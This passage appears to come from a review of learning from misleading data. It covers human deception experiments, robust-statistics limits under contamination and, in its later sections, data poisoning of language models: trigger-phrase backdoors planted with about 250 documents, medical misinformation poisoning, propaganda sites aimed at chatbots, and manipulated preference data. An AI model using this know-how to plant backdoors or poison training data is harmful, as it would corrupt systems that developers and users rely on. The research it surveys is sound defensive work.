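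A helpful provider marks the corners of the rectangle, so the learner should draw a tight rectangle around the points labeled as inside it. A misleading provider who expects to be trusted will pick inside points that suggest a small rectangle when the real one is large. A learner who recognizes this should draw a large rectangle. If the points are random, every rectangle that fits them is equally likely.

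An earlier paper by the same team, *Inferring the truth from deception* (2023), described two experiments with this game, with 798 and 804 participants. Each participant guessed eight rectangles on a 10-by-10 grid, using four points that a provider gave them for each one. The provider was helpful, random, "misleading" or "uninformative". The last two were both unhelpful, but the misleading provider believed that the learner trusted them, while the uninformative one knew that the learner did not. Half of the participants read a description of the provider, including what the provider stood to gain, and the others saw only the points. On two of the eight rectangles, everyone saw the same points, so any difference in their answers had to come from what they believed about the provider.

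In the first experiment, people in every group drew fairly tight rectangles, as if the provider were helping. In the second, participants saw the true rectangle after every other round. Those with a helpful provider drew tight rectangles, much as the Bayesian model predicts, even without a description of the provider. The others drew wider rectangles, but no wider than random points would justify. They had learned to stop treating the points as corners, but had not learned to expect a large rectangle. Many said they were unsure how to interpret the clues and had guessed.

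Afterwards, participants chose which of the four kinds of provider they had faced. When the provider was one of the two unhelpful kinds, the researchers counted either unhelpful answer as correct, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Provider | Correct with a description, first and second experiment | Correct without one |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 82%, 94% | 46%, 76% |
| Random | 64%, 51% | 30%, 30% |
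| Misleading | 83%, 81% | 5%, 3% |
| Uninformative | 89%, 82% | 47%, 47% |

Alister and colleagues conclude that participants could tell when a provider was unhelpful but didn't know what to do about it. The table supports this only for participants who had read in advance that the provider would profit from their mistakes. Those who had to judge from the points alone were deceived. Almost none of them identified the misleading provider, even after seeing several true rectangles.

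Alister, Ransom and Perfors found that playing a misleading provider did not make people better at handling one (*Practicing deception does not make you better at handling it*, 2024). In the 2026 paper, experience as a provider even made it harder for people to treat random points as random.

The team calls this a "helpful bias", and it resembles the strong expectation of helpfulness that Shafto and colleagues attributed to three-year-olds. The rectangle game may exaggerate the bias, because the model's predictions assume that people consider all rectangles equally likely at the start. If people expected small or medium-sized ones, they would have avoided large rectangles whatever they thought of the provider.

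### Learning from sources known to be unreliable

People usually encounter the same sources repeatedly and build beliefs from many small reports. Psychologists imitate this with "bandit" tasks, in which a participant repeatedly chooses between options such as slot machines and learns from the results which one pays best. In a version about disinformation, 204 participants never saw whether the machine they chose had paid out. Instead, one of three computerised informants told them the result, and participants knew that these informants told the truth 100%, 75% and 50% of the time. Their bonus depended on the real payouts.

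An ideal learner would ignore the 50% informant. Participants learned most from the truthful informant and least from the worst, but they were still about five percentage points more likely to choose a machine again after the 50% informant reported a win than after it reported a loss. They may not have realised that lying half the time makes a source worthless, because the instructions didn't say so. The effect is also uncertain, because an earlier experiment with 104 people found no sign of it.

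Participants also departed from Bayes' rule in two ways that don't depend on that point. They learned only from good news when the informant was one of the two who sometimes lied. They also gave the truthful informant more weight than the Bayesian model did, especially just after hearing from an unreliable informant about the same pair of machines.

A source that always exaggerates by the same amount should be easier to handle than one that lies at random, since the learner can subtract the exaggeration. In *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran had 200 people run an imaginary art gallery. Participants chose paintings to sell, with average prices from $17 to $29, and an agency estimated each sale price. Some agencies overestimated by $3 on average, some underestimated by $3, and others were unbiased. The instructions attributed any bias to the prices an agency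 was used to, so the agencies had no motive to deceive. Participants first saw true prices next to the estimates, and later only the estimates.

Participants identified each of the three types of agency between 62% and 71% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. They also adjusted for bias in the right direction, but not far enough. Compared with how they treated unbiased agencies, they took an average of $1.90 off the high estimates and added $0.95 to the low ones, though the difference between these two corrections could be chance. They learned at the same rate from all three types, so they were reinterpreting the biased estimates rather than learning less from doubtful sources. They still went on to favour paintings that an optimistic agency had priced.

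Watching for bias had drawbacks. Participants chose the better painting less often while they could see the true prices than afterwards, when they had only the agencies' estimates. Vidal-Perez and colleagues think that learning about the agencies left less attention for learning about the paintings. Once the true prices were hidden, participants also tended to think an unbiased agency was pessimistic if they had met it alongside an optimistic one, and optimistic if they had met it alongside a pessimistic one.

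### Does the task explain the difference?

People seem to have done worse in these studies than in the vignettes about advisers on commission, where their ratings closely followed a Bayesian model. The vignettes stated the adviser's motive, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the urn game and the descriptions in the rectangle game also made the sender's motive plain.

Part of the gap comes from how researchers measured success. The advice experiments correlated ratings with predictions, and a correlation can be high even if every adjustment is too small. Farina and colleagues' receivers would have scored very well on that measure. With K at 1, they lowered their answers by 19 points when N rose from 1 to 10 and by 17 when it rose to 50, but the right reductions were 29 and 26. Their answers correlate almost perfectly with the correct ones across the three values of N,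 although they made only about two thirds of the adjustment. The vignettes had no correct answers, so researchers could not have detected such a shortfall there.

Unseen data can't be the whole explanation either. People corrected too little even though the art agencies hid nothing that would have changed the right correction and the arithmetic took only one subtraction.

The kind of mistake does seem to change with the task. When a source earns a commission or habitually overestimates, learners can tell which way to adjust, and adults generally adjust that way, though not always far enough. When learners must reconstruct what the source left out, many adults make no correction at all, as in Enke's experiments. When the right response is something other than believing less, as with the rectangles, even people who know that the source is against them don't find it. These studies differ in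 participants, stakes and measures, so the comparison is suggestive at best. A direct test would give the same people a commission problem and a selection problem with the same Bayesian answer, and pay them for accuracy on both.

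## Learning guarantees when part of the data is corrupted

In the rectangle game, people who knew that a provider was misleading them still couldn't tell how to adjust, because the right correction depended on the provider's strategy. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed methods that limit the damage without requiring the learner to know the strategy. The learner assumes only that an adversary controls at most a fraction η of the data, called the contamination fraction, and can put anything in that share.

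### Five bad readings in a hundred

Suppose a learner has 100 readings from an instrument. Genuine readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but an adversary has replaced five of them with readings of 1,000. The average of all 100 is now about 50. The median, which is the middle value when the readings are in order, moves only to about 0.07. That is less than the shift of about 0.13 that chance alone typically causes in the median of 95 genuine readings.

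Raising 1,000 to a million doesn't change the median, because the order of the readings stays the same. The adversary does better by choosing which readings to replace. Replacing the five lowest moves the median by about 0.13 instead of 0.07.

An estimator's breakdown point is the share of the data an adversary must alter to push the estimate as far as they like. Altering a single reading is enough to do this to the average, while the median requires altering half of them. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) studies the lowest achievable error against an adversary who sees the honest data, knows the learner's method and can alter any number of readings short of half.

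Collecting more data doesn't remove the remaining error. With a million readings, chance shifts the median by only about 0.001, but if 5% are still planted at 1,000, the median is still off by 0.07. No other method can guarantee a smaller error. An adversary who adds 5% of the readings can produce exactly the same mixture whether the true mean is −0.066 or +0.066. A learner can't tell from that mixture which mean is right, and can do no better than answer 0. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses this kind of argument to show that every estimator can be wrong by an amount at least proportional to η.

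### The limit on accuracy

The same argument limits how well a learner can pick up a rule from labelled examples. *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985), by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, extended his theory of such learning to allow errors in the data. In his malicious-error model, each example is genuine with probability 1 − η; otherwise an adversary supplies it. The adversary knows the correct rule and the learner's current state, and has unlimited computing power.

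Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for almost any class of rules, a learner can guarantee an error rate below ε on honest examples only if

η < ε/(1 + ε)

For 90% accuracy, ε is 0.1, so the adversary must control less than 9.1% of the examples. For 99% accuracy, the limit is just under 1%.

To see why, imagine learning which mushrooms are edible. One type makes up 10% of all mushrooms, and the learner can already classify every other type. It receives 1,000 honest examples, 100 of which show the uncertain type with its correct label. An adversary adds 100 more examples of that type, all with the wrong label. The learner now has 100 "edible" labels and 100 "poisonous" ones for the type, and would have the same data if the truth were reversed. It can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, its error rate is 10%. Ten times as much data with the same share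 corrupted would not help, because the labels would still be evenly split, 1,000 to 1,000.

Kearns and Li's own proof works the same way, but uses two possible rules and four kinds of example. It also covers adversaries who control more of the data than the limit, since they can make the surplus examples honest.

Adversarial errors are so harmful because the adversary chooses where to place them. If 30% of all labels were wrong at random, the doubtful mushrooms would still have the correct label 70% of the time, and enough examples would reveal it. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy under random label errors, as long as the error rate stays clearly below half. Under adversarial errors, however, the learner's error rate is in effect at least η.

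A learner that sees only positive examples is much more vulnerable. Suppose there are 21 rare types of mushroom. One is poisonous, and the other 20 together make up 10% of edible mushrooms, or 0.5% each. If an adversary passes off the poisonous type as edible in about 0.5% of examples, the learner can't distinguish it from the other 20. Kearns and Li use this argument to show that, for some common classes of rules, the tolerable contamination is roughly inversely proportional to the number of features in the rule.

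Kearns and Li showed that when η is less than ε/4, which is below the general limit, a learner with enough examples can succeed by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. As η approaches the limit, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as ε/Δ², where Δ is the gap between η and the limit, according to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*. Reducing that gap to a tenth of its size can require 100 times as many examples.

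These limits apply to learners that must give a fixed answer to each question. A learner that tosses a coin for the doubtful mushrooms will be wrong about half of them, so its overall error rate is 5% whichever answer is true. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, found the best error rates that such randomised learners can guarantee under several kinds of attack. With 10% contamination, they are as follows:

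| What the adversary can do | Best guarantee with fixed answers | Best guarantee with randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a random 10% of the examples | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Choose which 10% of the examples to replace | 20% | 15% |
| Choose which 10% to replace, when the learner also has trustworthy unlabelled examples | 20% | 10% |
| Choose which 10% of the labels to change | 20% | 10% |

An adversary who can choose which examples to replace has an advantage, because they can remove honest evidence as well as add false evidence. If the doubtful type makes up 20% of mushrooms, changing the labels on half of that type is enough to hide whether it is edible. Trustworthy unlabelled examples help the learner because they show how common each type is, though not which types are edible.

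Randomising is equivalent to giving a probability, as a weather forecast does. It lowers the average error, but it still doesn't show whether the doubtful mushrooms are safe.

### Corruption spread over many measurements

Most data sets record many measurements for each item, which gives an adversary more ways to conceal planted items. The obvious way to extend the median to such data is to take it separately for each measurement. With 5% contamination, each median may be off by 0.07, but the adversary can shift all of them at once using the same planted items. The straight-line distance between the estimate and the truth is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so with 10,000 measurements it can reach 0.07 × 100, or about 7.

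Removing items that look extreme doesn't solve this. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, an uncorrupted item typically lies about 100 from the true mean, because the deviations in its 10,000 measurements add up. An adversary who controls 5% of the items can place them all at that distance in the same direction. None of them looks extreme, but together they pull the average 5 units away from the true mean.

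In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) gave some of the first efficient methods whose error doesn't grow with the number of measurements per example. The older Tukey median also achieves this, but it is impractical to compute when there are many measurements per example.

One of their methods, called filtering, relies on the fact that planted items can move the average far only if they pull in roughly the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction. In the example, honest items have a variance of 1 in every direction, while the planted items raise it to about 476 along the line where they lie. Filtering works as follows:

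1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance there is close to what honest data would produce, return the average.
3. Otherwise, remove or give less weight to items that lie too far out in that direction, and go back to step 1.

Each round may remove some honest items, but the method is designed to remove more planted ones. Some planted items can survive, but if they point in random directions, their effects largely cancel and the learner doesn't need to find them.

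Diakonikolas and Kane show how the variance of the data limits the adversary. If a fraction η of the data is planted and shifts the average by δ, it adds at least about δ²/η to the variance in the direction of the shift. With 5% contamination, a shift of 1 adds 20, which is easy to detect. A shift of 0.1 adds only 0.2, which may go undetected, but a shift that small does little harm.

The method depends on knowing something about the honest data. If the honest data are close to a normal distribution with known variance, the final error is roughly proportional to η√log(1/η), where η is the fraction of data that is corrupted. For 5% corruption, this is about 0.09, before a constant factor. If the learner knows only an upper limit on the variance, the error is proportional to √η, or about 0.22. With no assumptions, there may be no useful guarantee. Filtering may remove a small group of honest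 but unusual items because it can look just like a coordinated attack.

The learner doesn't need to know η exactly. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest running the method with a range of values for η and using the data to choose among the results. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025) extends filtering to learning rules from labelled examples. For some classes of rules, the extended method gives near-optimal guarantees even when the adversary has added far more than half of the training set.

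### When most of the data are bad

A learner usually can't identify one correct answer if half or more of its data are corrupted. If 50 readings cluster around 0 and 50 around 10, the adversary could have produced either cluster. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant (2016) show that the learner can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth.

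Suppose only 20 of 100 readings are honest. The adversary can use the other 80 to build four false clusters as large as the honest one, so the learner might see clusters around 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. It can list all five centres as candidates. Planted readings close to the honest ones can't shift the honest cluster's centre far, while those further away form their own clusters. In general, if a share α of the data is honest, the number of candidates the learner needs depends on 1/α, not on the size of the data set. The best candidate's error is roughly proportional to σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the honest data. When α is 0.2, σ/√α is about 2.2σ, and the error bound also includes constant and logarithmic factors.

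The learner can then use a small set of trusted data to pick out the right candidate. In this example, one verified honest reading would almost certainly be enough, because the clusters are ten standard deviations apart. For a list of m candidates, Charikar and colleagues expect the number of verified items needed to grow only with log(m).

This is especially useful when each item has many measurements. With 10,000 measurements per item, the average of ten trusted items would typically be about 32 from the true mean. The learner can instead get candidates for the mean from the large, untrusted data set and use the trusted items only to choose among them. To choose between two candidates, it only has to check which one the trusted items are nearer to along the line that joins them.

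However, the final answer can't be more accurate than the best candidate on the list. Earlier algorithms produced only rough lists, so learners that used them with trusted data also had large errors. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) studies how much more accurate the lists can be.

### Compared with the Bayesian approach

Bayes' rule alone doesn't protect a learner from planted data. If the learner assumes that all 100 instrument readings are genuine and normally distributed, it will conclude with great confidence that the true value is about 50. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that the most likely value under such a model is the average, which an adversary can move as far as they like. If the learner instead assumes that each reading has a 5% chance of being any number between −10,000 and 10,000, the five readings of 1,000 lose almost all their influence.

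Robust methods need a limit on the contamination fraction and some facts about honest data, such as their variance, whereas the Bayesian selection formula needs the probability that each type of source would show these data under each hypothesis. If the learner can supply these probabilities, it can use data that a robust method could not.

If an art agency adds $3 to every price estimate, a Bayesian learner who knows this can correct them all, but a robust method would have to treat every estimate as corrupted. Similarly, a promoter who shows a doctor only the best three of ten patients hides 70% of the results, well beyond what the median can tolerate, but a doctor who knew the promoter's rule could still learn something from the three shown.

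Robust methods can also use honest data less efficiently. When nobody has tampered with the instrument, the median of 100 readings is only about as accurate as the average of 64. A Bayesian learner who is unsure about the source also learns more slowly from honest data, as the vigilant listener did.

A wrong model of the source can be worse than no model. If the doctor mistakes the promoter for the opponent who shows the worst results, three successes from the poorer treatment will make the doctor 99.98% sure that it is the better one, compared with 93% if the doctor had assumed the results were picked at random. Similarly, a learner who expects inflated instrument readings might discard the five highest. If the adversary has instead planted five readings of −1,000, discarding the highest five moves the average from about −50 to about −53. The median would be off by only 0.07, whether the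 planted readings were too high or too low.

A detailed model of the source is therefore most useful when the learner has good evidence for it, such as known payments or a long, checkable record. If the learner is guessing at the adversary's strategy, or the adversary can change it after finding out what the learner expects, it is safer to assume only a limit on η. But that limit can also be wrong, and if the adversary has planted 60 of the 100 readings at 1,000, the median is 1,000.

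*Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) offers a method for learners who know how reliable their sources are but not what those sources want. Each item has its own known probability of corruption. For data that lie within a fixed range, the algorithm gives an item less weight as this probability rises, and no weight above a cut-off. The cut-off depends on the rest of the data. A learner with only a few items that are unlikely to be corrupted should also use less reliable ones to reduce random error, while a learner with plenty of clean items should ignore the less reliable ones.

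### Why the guarantees don't protect language models

Most of these guarantees limit average error, so they may not protect against an adversary who wants a language model to be wrong about only one thing. Suppose a training set has a million documents spread evenly over 1,000 topics. An adversary who can replace 0.1% of the documents can replace every one on a single topic. The model might then be wrong about that topic every time, yet if all topics come up equally often, its average error is only 0.1%. This is consistent with Kearns and Li's limit. They note that a learner can in effect ignore very unlikely examples because these contribute so little to its error.

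*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks on a single question, where the adversary knows which question the learner will face and the learner does not. If one of the available rules is always right, the lowest error the learner can guarantee on that question is proportional to dη. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the available rules are by the largest number of examples they can label in every possible combination.

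The value of d matters because the more separate things a learner can learn, the less data supports each one. If the answers on d topics are unrelated, an adversary who controls a share η of all the data can concentrate that share on one topic and control about dη of the data there.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies the harder case in which no available rule is always right. Its example is a learner that must predict the next toss of a coin. Suppose the coin is fair and the learner predicts whichever side came up more often in 10,000 earlier tosses. Without an adversary, the learner would be wrong half the time. An adversary who knows the next result can alter 100 of the earlier tosses, or 1%, and make the learner wrong about 98% of the time.

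Randomising helps here too. If the learner's chance of predicting heads rises gradually with the share of heads, a small change to the data has only a small effect on the prediction. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the best randomised learner can keep its extra error to √(dη), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This bound holds even if the adversary sees the random numbers the learner will use.

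These results offer little reassurance about large models. Even if d were only a million, dη would reach 1 when the adversary controlled one document in a million, and the guarantee would be empty. The theory therefore can't rule out a successful attack at that level, though the attack might still fail, because the limits describe the worst possible case and real training data may be easier to learn from.

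Other assumptions also fail. Developers rarely have a reliable limit on how much of their scraped text an adversary controls, and researchers have found that a fixed number of planted documents can be enough for an attack even as the training set grows. The normal variance of web text is also unknown, so a filter that removed unusual clusters might remove a minority language or a specialist field along with an attack. Charikar and colleagues' general results assume that the function the learner minimises is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, but the functions minimised in training large neural networks are not convex. Even perfect protection from planted text would only bring the model closer to what it would have learned from the remaining documents, including false claims their authors sincerely believed.

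Trusted data can help only if they cover the behaviour the adversary targeted. A random sample of 1,000 verified documents has a 37% chance of missing a topic that appears in one document in 1,000. If the planted text changes the model's behaviour only after a phrase that honest writers never use, no sample of honest documents, however large, will contain the phrase.

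## What misleading training text does to language models

Pretraining rewards a language model for matching its training text, whether or not the text is true. The model's penalty, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

Suppose 70% of the web pages that name Australia's capital give it as Canberra and 30% give it as Sydney. A model that can't distinguish these pages gets its lowest average loss, 0.61, by giving Canberra a probability of 70%. If it gave Canberra 99% because Canberra is correct, its average loss would be 1.39. Training therefore penalises the model for giving a common falsehood a lower probability than its frequency in the data.

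Training does indirectly reward a model for tracking which sources are reliable. Suppose 60% of the pages come from careful sites that always name Canberra, and 40% come from careless sites that name it a quarter of the time. A model that can recognise the type of site from its style can predict each type separately, which cuts its average loss to 0.22. Careful sites also tend to agree with one another on other subjects, so learning from one helps the model predict the text of the others.

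Learning to predict text can teach a model to tell careful sites from careless ones, but it doesn't determine which kind the model will imitate when a user asks a question. The incentive to tell them apart is also weakest where an attacker is most likely to plant a page. If the page looks like the work of a careful site, the model has no cue that sets it apart. Accepting it also doesn't make any other document harder to predict when nobody else writes about the subject.

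### A few hundred documents

Researchers at first measured poisoning attacks by the fraction of training data that was poisoned. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. A 2024 experiment implanted several kinds of behaviour by poisoning 0.1% of the training data. If an attack needs a fixed fraction, it should get harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. An attacker who needed 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens would have to poison 260 million tokens.

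Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends far more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise, a kind of hidden behaviour that researchers call a backdoor.

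The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest training set.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well a given number of planted examples worked.

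Clean text probably fails to dilute the attack because honest writers don't use the trigger phrase. An attacker who controls 0.00016% of the training set can therefore control everything that follows that phrase. Learning to predict gibberish after the phrase lowers the loss on the planted documents without raising it on other text. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of the dilution.

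The study doesn't show that 250 documents can make a model believe something false. A false claim about a familiar subject would have to compete with everything honest writers have said about it. In its account of the study, Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to implant insecure code or get around safety training than to cause gibberish. It also notes that nobody yet knew whether the pattern would hold for larger models.

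Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they implanted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. An attacker must also get the poisoned documents into the training set, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing them.

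### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted AI-written medical misinformation in the Pile, a widely used training dataset. The misinformation was about subjects that honest writers also cover. The researchers first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of three topics. The resulting models gave more misinformation on the targeted topic and, according to the technology news site TechSpot, more harmful answers on medical subjects that the attack hadn't touched.

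The researchers then tried smaller amounts. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers at that level contained incorrect information. The attack didn't cause all of these errors, since models trained on clean data make mistakes too.

One million tokens is more than twice the planted text that Souly and colleagues needed, yet the effect was much less complete. This is consistent with honest documents limiting the effect of planted ones. But the two experiments used different models, datasets and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

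Standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, did not reveal the damage. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five of them. One likely reason is that a benchmark score, like a guarantee about average error, can hide a failure on one subject. If an attack makes a model get three more questions wrong out of 1,000, its score falls by 0.3 percentage points, but a score of 70% would typically vary by about 1.4 points depending on which questions were chosen.

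Averaging may not be the whole explanation, because the harm also spread to other medical subjects. Medical benchmarks are mostly multiple choice, and a model might choose correctly but still give harmful advice when it writes its own answer. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that developers shouldn't use benchmark scores as their main evidence of safety.

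Alber and colleagues proposed instead to screen a model's answers by comparing each one with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works. If 7% of a model's answers were harmful, about 0.6% of all its answers would still reach users as harmful advice. The 91.9% figure doesn't measure how often the method rejects good advice.

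This screening depends on a second record that the attacker can't edit, as does the comparison of journal articles with the FDA's files. It is therefore less useful for new treatments, or in fields where nobody has built such a database. It also doesn't change the model, and TechSpot reports that the researchers tried to repair poisoned models after training and failed.

### Propaganda in search results and training data

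Outside the laboratory, the best-known suspected attempt to plant text for language models is the Pravda network. Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. It called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the group's researchers described corrupting chatbots only as the network's "potential intent".

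A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so they can repeat a Pravda article that was never in their training data. The result is therefore not necessarily evidence that the network had poisoned that data, though many people took it that way. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) conflates training data with data retrieved while answering. The headline is about training data, but NewsGuard's statement in the article is about "retrieved data".

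A developer can block an unreliable site from search results in a day, but removing its influence from a trained model may require retraining the model.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, dispute the size of the problem. In April 2025 they put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 14 of these came from Gemini. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers but used them to support a false claim in only four. About a third of the other 30 still presented the Pravda site as one side in a set of conflicting reports.

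Alyukov and colleagues argue that NewsGuard's 33% is too high because NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. They also say NewsGuard counted answers that identified a claim as disinformation along with answers that repeated it, and didn't publish its full set of questions. UTS (2025), an Australian university, reports that in an informal test later that year, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected as false two of the claims NewsGuard had tested.

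Almost all the Pravda citations came in response to questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered, such as specific claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to "data voids", subjects on which little reliable material exists. They reason that if the network had groomed the models successfully, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

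That inference is doubtful, because a sensible propagandist would concentrate on subjects that nobody else covers, where planted text faces no competition. An article in Riddle similarly argues that the finding about data voids is compatible with NewsGuard's. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create some data voids deliberately. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that someone asking ordinary questions about the war in Ukraine was unlikely to get Pravda's version of events from these chatbots. Even that conclusion rests on 13 questions put to models from early 2025.

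Neither percentage measures how the articles affect a model through training. Alyukov and colleagues chose chatbots linked to search engines and used them through their ordinary websites, so they couldn't separate what a model had learned from what it had just looked up. Researchers could test the effect of training by switching off search and asking about false claims that appear only on Pravda sites, or by training two models on data that differ only in whether they include the network's articles.

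### Code marked "do not use"

A curator may also include bad material for a good reason and label it as bad. Programming guides, for example, often show insecure code to teach readers to avoid it. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, December 2025) reported that such labels did little to stop a language model from copying the code.

Enkhbayar, the preprint's only author, fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with about three billion parameters. The training data for most versions mixed ordinary code with some material about security flaws. Enkhbayar then asked each version to write code that could easily contain these flaws, such as a database query.

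| Material about security flaws in the fine-tuning data | Share of outputs with flawed code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Flawed code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, as in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| None, with extra examples of secure code | 10.0% |

Enkhbayar found no statistically significant difference between the models trained with and without warnings, and attributes this to what they learn to predict. In the training data, flawed code follows the words "DO NOT USE", so the models learn that one follows the other but not why the writer put them together.

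The preprint doesn't state how many outputs Enkhbayar scored, but every rate in the table fits a sample of 30. If the sample was that size, the warnings could have lowered the rate of flawed code by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by as much as 14. The rise from 16.7% to 76.7% is much too large to be chance, so the warnings clearly didn't prevent the model from learning the code, though they may have helped a little.

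The model trained on warnings also reproduced a warning in every output. It had learned to write flawed code labelled as flawed, which is different from treating flawed code as good. A programmer who asked for a database query would still get an insecure one, but with a warning.

Enkhbayar looked for a mechanism in a second small model, Gemma-2-2B. One internal feature, associated with running code, was about equally active for flawed code with and without a warning, and much less active for secure code. Enkhbayar takes this to mean that the model doesn't distinguish describing a flaw from introducing one. But the model was writing flawed code in both cases, so some overlap is unsurprising.

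Most instructions meant to correct the fine-tuned model failed, including asking it to write secure code, but telling it that its training might be compromised reduced flawed code to zero. These tests are hard to interpret because at least one started from a rate of only 7%, far below the 76.7% in the main experiment, and the preprint doesn't explain the gap.

Enkhbayar acknowledges that the result may not extend to larger models or to factual claims. Other evidence suggests that models can learn to use context to decide what to write. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful requests, it learned to comply if the trigger was present and to refuse if it wasn't, because the training data contained examples of both. In Enkhbayar's data, the words "DO NOT USE" always came before the code they warned against. A label may work only if the training data also show how the model should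 respond to it, which training with source tags tries to do.

### Choosing among a model's own outputs

An attacker can also mislead a model without writing anything. Some companies show users several outputs from a model, let them pick the ones they like, and train the next version on those picks, so the users curate the training data. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) studied what happens when a rival company pays some users to pick badly.

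In their model, honest users pick an output x in proportion to a weight w(x), which is higher the more they like it. Malicious users, who make up a fraction φ of the total, use a different weight v(x). If users choose among many outputs, and the company trains only on their picks, the share of outputs of type x changes from p(x) to

p(x) × [(1 − φ) × w(x)/w̄ + φ × v(x)/v̄]

where w̄ and v̄ are the average weights over the model's current outputs. Outputs that users like more than average become more common in each round.

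Suppose an image generator starts with equal numbers of landscapes and portraits. Honest users give landscapes three times the weight of portraits, and malicious users do the reverse. After one round, landscapes make up 75% of the images if there are no malicious users, and 65% if 20% of users are malicious. If the process repeats with fewer than 25% malicious users, landscapes eventually make up all the images, as they would if every user were honest. With 30% malicious users, the mix settles at 90% landscapes, and with 40% it settles at 70%.

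Wei and Zhang prove more generally that the model keeps moving towards what honest users want if the malicious users' weights are positively correlated with the honest users' weights. If the correlation is negative, the model may still do so, as in the example with 20%, but there is no guarantee.

A well-planned attack can do more damage than this example suggests. Wei and Zhang tested image generators on a standard set of pictures in ten categories, with simulated users who liked aeroplanes best. The attacker reversed 20% of the recorded preferences between pairs of images. When the attacker chose these pairs at random, the model still produced a reasonable number of images from the favourite categories, although results varied widely between runs. When an algorithm chose the pairs whose reversal would do the most harm, the model mostly produced images from the categories that users liked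 least, such as horses and ships.

The images looked about as good as before, so a company that checked only their quality might not notice the attack. Wei and Zhang simulated the attack with image generators, and the attacker knew how many of its changes would reach the training data. They didn't test language models, though companies also collect users' preferences between chatbot answers.

Mixing in real images, a common way to stabilise models that train on their own outputs, didn't solve the problem because it pulled the model back towards the original mix of pictures rather than towards what the users wanted. Removing unusual-looking picks would risk discarding an honest minority, as with other kinds of data. It might also miss Wei and Zhang's attack, which already penalises choices that stray too far from what honest users would pick.

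## Training language models to take account of sources

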